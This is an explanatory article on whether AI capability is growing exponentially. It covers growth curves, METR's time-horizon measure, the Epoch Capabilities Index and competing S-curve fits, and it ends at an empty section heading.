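# Whether AI capability can keep growing exponentially, and what AI is doing to work, security, war and daily life

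## What exponential growth means and what is said to be growing

AI capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can carry out. The most closely watched measures of it have risen quickly and fairly steadily for several years, and researchers, investors and officials now describe the rise as exponential. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It rates each model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the resulting chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, who check it for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up.

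People disagree about how AI will progress from here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, describes three courses as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent pace. Or it could accelerate dramatically, if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Each course roughly matches a curve with a simple formula.

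### Three growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If x₀ is its size at the start and T its doubling time, then its size at time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity grows exponentially when its speed of growth is proportional to its size, so when it is three times as large, it grows three times as fast. Its doubling time stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially and take 35 years to double.

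A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling. Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, devised it in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space. With K for the ceiling, m for the date of the midpoint and T for the doubling time of the early phase, the formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

The quantity x grows at its early percentage rate multiplied by (1 − x/K), the fraction of the ceiling K not yet reached. It grows at 99% of its early rate when x is 1% of K, and at half that rate when x is half of K. The percentage rate keeps falling after that, and the curve flattens out just below K.

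A logistic curve and the exponential that matches its early phase look alike for a long time. Four doublings before the logistic curve's midpoint, the exponential is only about 6% higher. At the midpoint it is twice as high, and three doubling times later it is nine times as high. Measurements of AI are much too rough to detect a 6% gap. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Many models together give a firmer trend than any one of them, but it is still hard to tell from the shape of the early record whether a ceiling exists, let alone how high it is. Judging that also requires looking at what feeds the growth and what might run out.

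Even if growth has a ceiling, that ceiling may still be far off. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chipmaker Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and expected it to keep doubling. The pace later slowed to a doubling nearer every two years, but the trend, known as Moore's law, lasted more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth, because its doubling time keeps shrinking. In the simplest case, with C a constant and s a fixed future date,

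x(t) = C / (s − t)

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, then 1.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. At the end of that period, date s, the formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the term "technological Singularity" comes from it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, explains how AI could come to grow this way. If AI systems speed up AI research, the research yields more and better AI systems, which speed it up again. The report adds that in finite systems, frictions normally slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. For example, hyperbolic curves fit estimates of world population fairly well up to about the early 1970s, when growth began to slow. Nobody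 knows where such frictions would set in for AI research.

### From doubling time to yearly growth

Some sources give a doubling time and others a yearly factor. If T is the doubling time in months, a year contains 12/T doublings, so the quantity multiplies each year by

2^(12/T)

The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, a quantity that grows fourfold each year doubles every six months.

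Small differences in the doubling time T matter a great deal after a few years. Suppose a model can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles at a constant pace.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Task length after one year | Task length after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 1.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 12 months | 2 times | 2 hours | 8 hours |
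| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 hours | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 hours | about 1,000 hours |

Thirty-five hours is about one working week, and a thousand hours is roughly half a year of full-time work. The two doubling times differ only by a factor of about two, but halving a doubling time squares the growth factor over any given period. (35 times 35 is about 1,200, and the result here is slightly lower because 3.6 months is slightly more than half of seven.) After one year the two forecasts are much closer, at 3.3 and 10 hours. Carrying a fitted trend forward for several years is therefore risky, even if it fits past data well.

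### Training, inference, compute and agents

Most of these systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, essentially a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In initial training, software runs huge amounts of text through the network. At each point, the network calculates probabilities for the next fragment of a word, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the fragment that actually follows slightly more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can sensibly continue almost any text, including a question.

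Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful outputs more likely. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by late 2025 all the major general-purpose models went through this kind of training, and that the year's gains in reasoning had come largely without bigger training runs.

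Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one fragment at a time. Developers can improve the answer by letting the model compute for longer and write out intermediate steps first. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Both training and inference require compute, the amount of calculation a job takes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A machine that performs a million billion of these every second performs nearly 10^20 in a day. Compute costs money because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Developers pay for training once per model but for inference every time somebody uses the model.

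An AI agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal, whereas a plain chatbot returns an answer and stops. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program opens the files, changes a line and runs the program's tests. Any error messages go back into the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops without a fix. Each step is another round of inference, so an agent can keep working and using compute for hours.

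### Inputs, test performance, use and effects

The claim that AI is growing exponentially can refer to at least four things: the inputs to AI, the performance of models on tests, how much people use them, and their effects on the world. People often cite evidence about one as evidence for another, which causes much of the confusion.

The case for exponential growth is simplest for inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Together these have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold each year. Algorithms have also improved, so achieving a fixed result in image recognition takes about a third as much compute as the year before. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold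 yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning how much hardware compute would have to grow to match this progress if algorithms didn't improve. They warn that every factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

How performance responds to all this is a separate matter. Suppose that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, a, to a test score S. Then

S = S₀ + a · log₂(C/C₀)

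where C is compute and the zeros mark starting values. If C doubles every T months, the logarithm is simply t/T, and the score becomes S₀ + a · t/T, a straight line. An input that grows tenfold a year then buys the same modest step every year. If capability is instead proportional to compute, it grows exponentially at the same rate as compute. If it follows the square root of compute, it still grows exponentially, but with a doubling time twice as long. Genewein and colleagues leave all of this open, and expect linear growth in frontier capability, exponential growth or anything in between.

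Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the unit. If four successive models can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, task length grows exponentially, but the number of doublings (0, 1, 2 and 3) rises in a straight line. So METR's exponential trend in task length does not conflict with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by a roughly steady number of points a year. The research institute Epoch AI produces this index by combining many tests into a single score per model. Neither scale is inherently the right one for measuring "capability" itself.

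*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's autumn 2026 figures for several of these quantities. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. By contrast, the work that agents do per researcher per day rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days, and the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from $1,500 in September to about $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own doubled, from 23% in March to 46%. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give agents as the models improved, so these two percentages may not be directly comparable.

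Performance can also start improving faster without faster growth in compute. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR felt sure that faster growth in compute was not the reason. But METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly.

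Growth in the number of people using AI must eventually flatten, however capable the models become, because the share of people using it cannot pass 100%. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries over half the population used them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate was probably below 10%. OpenAI's researchers demonstrate that hours of agent work per person have no obvious limit of this kind.

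Effects on the world are the hardest to measure and the slowest to arrive. Test tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check, but Lee observes that tasks at work depend on one another and on other people, and that colleagues may not agree on whether somebody did a job well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. Unlike test scores, his data concern actual work, though OpenAI's caution about the changing mix of tasks also applies to some of them. Giving agents harder work can hide an improvement in their abilities.

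The remaining questions are whether the growth can last and which of AI's effects depend on it. The first may have different answers for chips, test scores and users. Forecasts that AI will soon carry out projects that take people years depend on the best models continuing to improve, but existing capabilities can become cheaper even without such improvement. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the compute cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models gain no new capabilities. However, that fall in cost is also an exponential trend, and it would have to continue for a decade.

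## How AI capability is measured

Researchers mostly measure AI models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, much like an exam, and the result is usually the percentage a model gets right. This works well enough for comparing two models released in the same year, but badly over longer periods, because once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and further improvement no longer shows up in the scores.

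Benchmarks saturate more and more quickly, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon. Some designers respond by keeping only the questions that the best current models get wrong. Kwa and colleagues object that this biases any comparison with humans, because it selects for whatever the models are bad at. Scores on the new benchmark also can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If an older model scored 90% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 40% on a hard one, the percentages don't show how much better the newer model is. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are both attempts to put such models on one scale.

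### METR's time horizon

METR began with 170 tasks, most of them involving software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the one file in a list that contains a script. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Among them are a nine-minute task to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation and an eight-hour task to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The last seven are machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. A program marks every answer.

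METR then estimated how long each task takes a skilled human, using more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. People failed by giving up, answering wrongly or running out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the study. The models had no time limit and could fail only by answering wrongly. METR excludes failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.)

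Each model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, and METR fits a curve giving the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve again, but it slopes downwards and is plotted against the logarithm of task length instead of the date. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

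In an invented example, three models attempt 100 tasks at each of five lengths, and β is 1 for all three.

| Human time per task | Model A solves | Model B solves | Model C solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89 | 94 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| All 500 tasks | 250 | 297 | 342 |
| **50% horizon** | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
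| **80% horizon** | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Model A solves half of the one-hour tasks and 80% of the 15-minute tasks, so the table shows its 50% and 80% horizons directly. No task takes two hours, so Model B's two-hour horizon comes from the fitted curve, which crosses 50% between one and four hours.

A two-hour horizon means that Model B completes half of the tasks in one particular collection that take a person two hours. The model itself may well finish them in minutes. The result doesn't mean that it can do whatever a person can do in two hours.

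METR's estimates up to the spring of 2026 are now history, but they show how far the measure has moved.

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

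The horizon grew 180-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months, compared with one every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The values don't all come from the same set of tasks, because METR revised its suite in January 2026. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models then and reported that the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals.

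### Long tasks and the November 2026 update

The original suite had too few long tasks. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that the tasks that determined the time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR can place a model on the scale only if the model fails some tasks and solves others, and by 2026 the best models were failing very few.

With few long tasks, a single result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose a suite contains only five 16-hour tasks and a model solves nearly everything shorter. If it solves three of the five, the curve from the example above gives a horizon of 24 hours. If it solves four, the horizon is 64 hours. The actual interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, is about as wide as this example suggests. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimated horizon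 of Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the intervals were too wide to tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate happened to be high.

On 20 November 2026 METR published TH2, a new version of the measure, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The doubling time is now 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months in METR's earlier plot. METR still finds that some capabilities are improving exponentially.

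The longer tasks should narrow the intervals, but the human times for them are partly estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on a test problem is expensive. If METR has overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two, the horizons of the newest models could come out twice as long as they should. That would add a doubling to the trend that didn't come from any improvement in the models.

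The update also includes tests of judgment, according to Newsroom America, which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none properly useful. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge the designs, though also likely to be strict. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by the results. He welcomed the move towards more creative tests but thought much more work was needed.

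METR had found a similar divide earlier in the year, when it looked at agents working inside AI companies. It wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* that the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program or looking for security flaws. They were much weaker at work that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. So the steep trend in time horizons describes work that a computer can grade, and the tests of judgment are too few and too new to show a trend.

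### Reliability, human times and realistic tasks

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that the main weakness of language models is unreliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that METR's graph doesn't address this because it requires only 50% success. He adds that claims that Mythos has "broken" the graph depend on this low bar, since the old tasks would have left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success.

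The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In the invented example, Model A has a 50% horizon of one hour, but its 95% horizon is just over three minutes and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds. The 50% horizon may be enough for someone who can easily check the work and run the model again, but someone who can't check it at all needs a figure closer to the 99% horizon.

METR responds that it also publishes the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that this was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon but grew in much the same way. If β stays constant from model to model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same pace. But β can change, and Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter and no better than that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's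 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anyone who needed 80% reliability would have seen no progress from that model, so Marcus has a point about individual releases even if the long-run trends look alike.

METR's task suite is too small to estimate a 99% horizon, which is a practical reason to stop at 80%. Estimating a 99% horizon means counting rare failures on easy tasks, which takes hundreds of attempts. Also, if one task in a hundred has a faulty marking program, a perfect model would still appear to fail 1% of the time.

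Another criticism concerns the people whose times set the scale. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's own data show that the choice of people matters. When METR tried out problems from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the programmers who maintained the software. If the same ratio held across the suite, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for people who already know the code.

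Overstating how long tasks take people changes what a given horizon means more than it changes the trend. If every human completion time were ten times too long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Models would then reach any given task length 23 months later than the chart suggests if horizons double every seven months, or 13 months later if they double every four. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it would also change the growth rate.

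Witkin also considers the tasks too artificial to show much about real jobs, and METR itself lists several differences. The tasks don't involve other people or other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. To test how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real software problems with human time estimates, the horizon doubled even faster than on METR's suite.

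These checks make it less likely that the trend comes only from small, tidy puzzles. But they still concern software, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues don't rule out slower progress on the tasks that would automate a software engineer's job. Task length also isn't the only thing that affects whether a model succeeds. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

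### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human times altogether. It works only with the scores of many models on many benchmarks, and estimates from them how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. The formula for the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a number that says how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. Nobody knows these values beforehand. A program searches for the set of values that together come closest to reproducing all the recorded scores.

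The index can combine benchmarks that cover different models. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, their results link the two, so models tested on only one of the two can all be placed on the same scale. The index can therefore keep rising after any single benchmark has saturated.

The formula also shows how a benchmark saturates. On a benchmark with α = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models 10, 20, 30 and 40 points stronger score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each ten-point improvement therefore adds less to the score, first 23 percentage points, then 15, 7 and 3. Somebody watching only this benchmark would think progress was slowing, even though capability on the index was rising steadily.

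Jaeho Lee of Epoch reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. A single score leaves out differences between subjects. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Newer versions of both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, have since taken the top two places. Kelly Hong (2026) tested them for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

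The zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for IQ. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later changed the scale so that the same model scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so it makes no sense to call a model with 165 points 10% more capable than one with 150.

Those differences have a simple relation to METR's horizons. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year, so at the ECI's pace of about 14 points a year each doubling corresponds to 14/3, or roughly five, points. (At 3.6 months per doubling, it is slightly more than four.) With E for the ECI score, H for the time horizon and zeros for starting values, this gives

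H = H₀ · 2^((E − E₀)/5)

For example, Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would correspond to a horizon about 1.7 times as long. The rule applies to both the 50% and 80% horizons, provided β doesn't change. It is only a rough conversion between two sets of test results, and Naam's objection about real research work also applies to it.

Both measures use a logistic curve to turn the gap between a model's capability and a task's difficulty into a chance of success. In the ECI, the gap is C − D. In METR's method, it is the logarithm of the model's time horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length. An ECI score therefore corresponds to the *logarithm* of a time horizon. METR's chart shows a steep exponential while Epoch's shows a straight line because METR converts the logarithm back into hours, and the ECI has no such unit to convert to.

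### Whether "exponential" describes the models or the ruler

Neither of the two charts shows the real shape of AI progress, according to Gregory Lewis in *General capability* (2026). Measuring how fast capability is growing requires a scale with equal intervals, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Calling growth exponential also requires a true zero, because ratios mean nothing without one. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, let alone a true zero.

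The models above illustrate his case against taking hours at face value. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, the gain of a little over seven hours between these two models would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

Lewis also points out that METR's horizon is roughly an exponential function of the total score on METR's tasks. In the invented example, Model B solves 47 more tasks than Model A, and Model C solves 45 more than Model B. The horizon doubles with each of these nearly equal gains because the task lengths are spaced in equal multiples, from minutes to hours.

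The ECI has the same problem. Its formula assumes that going from 50% to 73% is as much improvement as going from 88% to 95%, and that this holds for every benchmark with the same α. Other curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis found that replacing the ECI scores with simple rankings, which don't show how far apart two models are, gives much the same results, with a correlation of about 0.97.

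The best reply is that human working time is a meaningful unit in itself. It has a true zero, and an eight-hour task occupies somebody for twice as long as a four-hour one. Hours are the natural measure for an employer who wants to know how large a piece of work an agent can take on without help, and growth in hours is literally exponential. The time a task takes a human also strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's post announcing the original study. METR suggested that this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps.

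That explanation partly supports Lewis, though. Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. If it improves to 99.5% per step, it has the same chance of completing about 138. Its horizon has doubled, its success rate per step has risen by half a percentage point, and its error rate has halved. All three descriptions are correct, but none of them measures how much more capable the agent has become. Lewis compares this to football, where running speed has a clear unit and faster players are generally better, but nobody thinks that a footballer who runs 10% faster is a 10% better footballer.

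In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian tested whether equal multiples of human time add equal difficulty for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian let the data determine the shape of the line instead. The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

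This flaw is real, but it affects only one stretch of the scale, which the best models crossed between GPT-4, with a time horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, with one of 40 minutes. Some of the doublings in 2023 and 2024 therefore took less improvement in ability than others. Later doublings came where the scale is more even, so the flaw can't explain why horizons have kept doubling quickly. The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, and Fithian recommends checking the scale again whenever a suite adds longer ones.

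Lewis's objection weakens forecasts about task length less than it weakens statements about capability in general. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and concluded that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That forecast doesn't depend on how many times harder a month-long task is than a day-long one. Redrawing the chart with the logarithm of hours on the vertical axis, or with equivalent ECI points, doesn't change the date at which the same fitted line crosses 167 hours. The forecast may still be wrong, since the trend may change or may not apply outside the test suite.

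A sudden bend in the record also remains after a smooth change of scale, whereas a gradual steepening may disappear. Both the ECI and the time horizon show faster progress from 2024, but Lewis doubts that they are separate enough to confirm each other. People design and choose benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day, so a change in the tests could produce the same bend in both. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason for caution, because the three measures on which Epoch found an acceleration draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their reinforcement learning.

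## Whether the record shows an exponential, an S-curve or an acceleration

More than one curve fits METR's time horizons. METR fitted an exponential. Others see one exponential until 2024 and a steeper one since, and in February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve that was about to level off. Because these curves nearly coincide over the past data and diverge afterwards, the models released since that February are a useful test.

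### An S-curve through METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own published results. METR had evaluated 28 models, and they kept the 15 that it labels as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and also tried an S-curve, but reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. The inflection point is the midpoint of the curve, where growth in hours per year stops rising and begins to fall. Ge and colleagues fitted

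h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the 50% horizon, d the model's release date and γ the ceiling, while δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the midpoint. Their best fit puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The two groups probably disagree mainly because they measure errors differently. METR worked with logarithms, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues worked with the horizons themselves. Suppose a curve gives 132 minutes for a model whose horizon is 120 minutes, and one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. The first error is 10% and the second is a factor of 30, but squaring the errors in minutes gives 144 for the first and less than 1 for the second. The S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models,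 which happened to come during a slow stretch, when the horizon was doubling about every seven months rather than every four.

Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. When intervals are as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a 12-minute error on a long horizon means very little.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't settle the matter, so they also propose a reason to expect a plateau. They treat capability as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more training text and more parameters. The other is reasoning, the trained habit of working through intermediate steps, which arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their formula is

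h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is the base part, r the reasoning part (zero for models without such training), and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Both parts follow S-curves. The fit puts the inflection point of the base part at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning part at 6 June 2026, which was still four months away. On this account, progress from scaling up base models was already fading when reasoning arrived, and the rapid early gains from reasoning hid the slowdown.

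They then prove a theorem about a simplified version, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply together. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint, by a shrinking percentage between the first and the last, and levels off after that. For example, if three technologies each double yearly in their early phase, their product grows eightfold a year, doubling every four months. When the first technology levels off, the doubling time becomes six months. When the second does, it becomes 12 months, and when the third does, growth stops.

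The plateau follows from the assumption that the list of technologies ends. Ge and colleagues similarly say that exponential growth stops without new breakthroughs, and they leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. The actual record steepened in 2024, but the simplified version can't produce an acceleration because its percentage growth only falls. The fitted model can, because reasoning switches on partway through, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

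The fit is weak evidence for the two-part model. The model had an error of 204 with S-curves for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials, which Ge and colleagues take as support for S-curves. But the exponential version includes a plain exponential like METR's as a special case, with γ₂ set to practically zero, and METR's curve has an error of only 340, so the exponential version could have had a much lower error. Its error was high because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks and then measured its error on the horizons. They acknowledge that the different fitting methods make such comparisons unfair.

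### The models measured since

The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted first levels off far too early. The ceiling of an S-curve is twice its height at the midpoint. OpenAI released GPT-5, with a horizon of about three hours, two months after the midpoint they found, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above six hours. Opus 4.6 appeared in the same month as their paper, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

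The two-part model is harder to judge, because its projection matched METR's until about 3 July 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours gives roughly nine hours by that date. The model's reasoning part was then just past half its ceiling, so it could at most about double the total, and the base part had little left to add. That suggests a plateau around 20 hours or below, about half a working week. This comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks twice since Ge and colleagues' data and the figure for Astra is secondhand. But Kinniment and colleagues, using the newest tasks, still find the horizon doubling every 3.6 months.

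Adding a third S-curve for whatever improved the AI models of 2026 could make the model fit the record. But with enough S-curves it would fit any record, and would no longer predict a plateau at any particular date. The more modest claim, that continued growth needs new sources of improvement, has not been refuted. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim was to show how fragile the forecasts are.

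### Why early data can't show the ceiling

Well before its midpoint m, a logistic curve with ceiling K and early doubling time T is nearly the same as an exponential, because the 1 in its denominator hardly matters:

x(t) ≈ K · 2^(−m/T) · 2^(t/T)

Early data from an S-curve with ceiling K and midpoint m show the doubling time T and the product K · 2^(−m/T), but not K or m separately. If K is twice as high and m comes one doubling time later, the product and the early curve stay the same.

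In this invented example, two S-curves both double every six months at first. One has a ceiling of 32 hours and reaches its midpoint at month 30, while the other has a ceiling of 1,024 hours and reaches its midpoint at month 60.

| Month | Measured horizon | Curve with 32-hour ceiling | Curve with 1,024-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 hours | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.9 hours | 3.6 | 4.0 |
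| 18 | 7.0 hours | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 24 | – | 11 | 16 |
| 36 | – | 21 | 60 |
| 48 | – | 28 | 205 |
| 60 | – | 31 | 512 |

Both curves fit every measurement to within 14%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's horizon measurements. But one curve's ceiling is 32 times as high as the other's, and by month 60 their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 16.

Doubling times lengthen as growth approaches a ceiling, which gives some warning of it. METR's doubling times have shortened instead. This is evidence against a ceiling close to today's horizons, but almost no evidence for or against a distant one. If the ceiling were 1,024 hours, growth would be only 4% slower than its early rate when horizons reached 40 hours, and that difference would be too small to detect.

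### The faster trend since 2024

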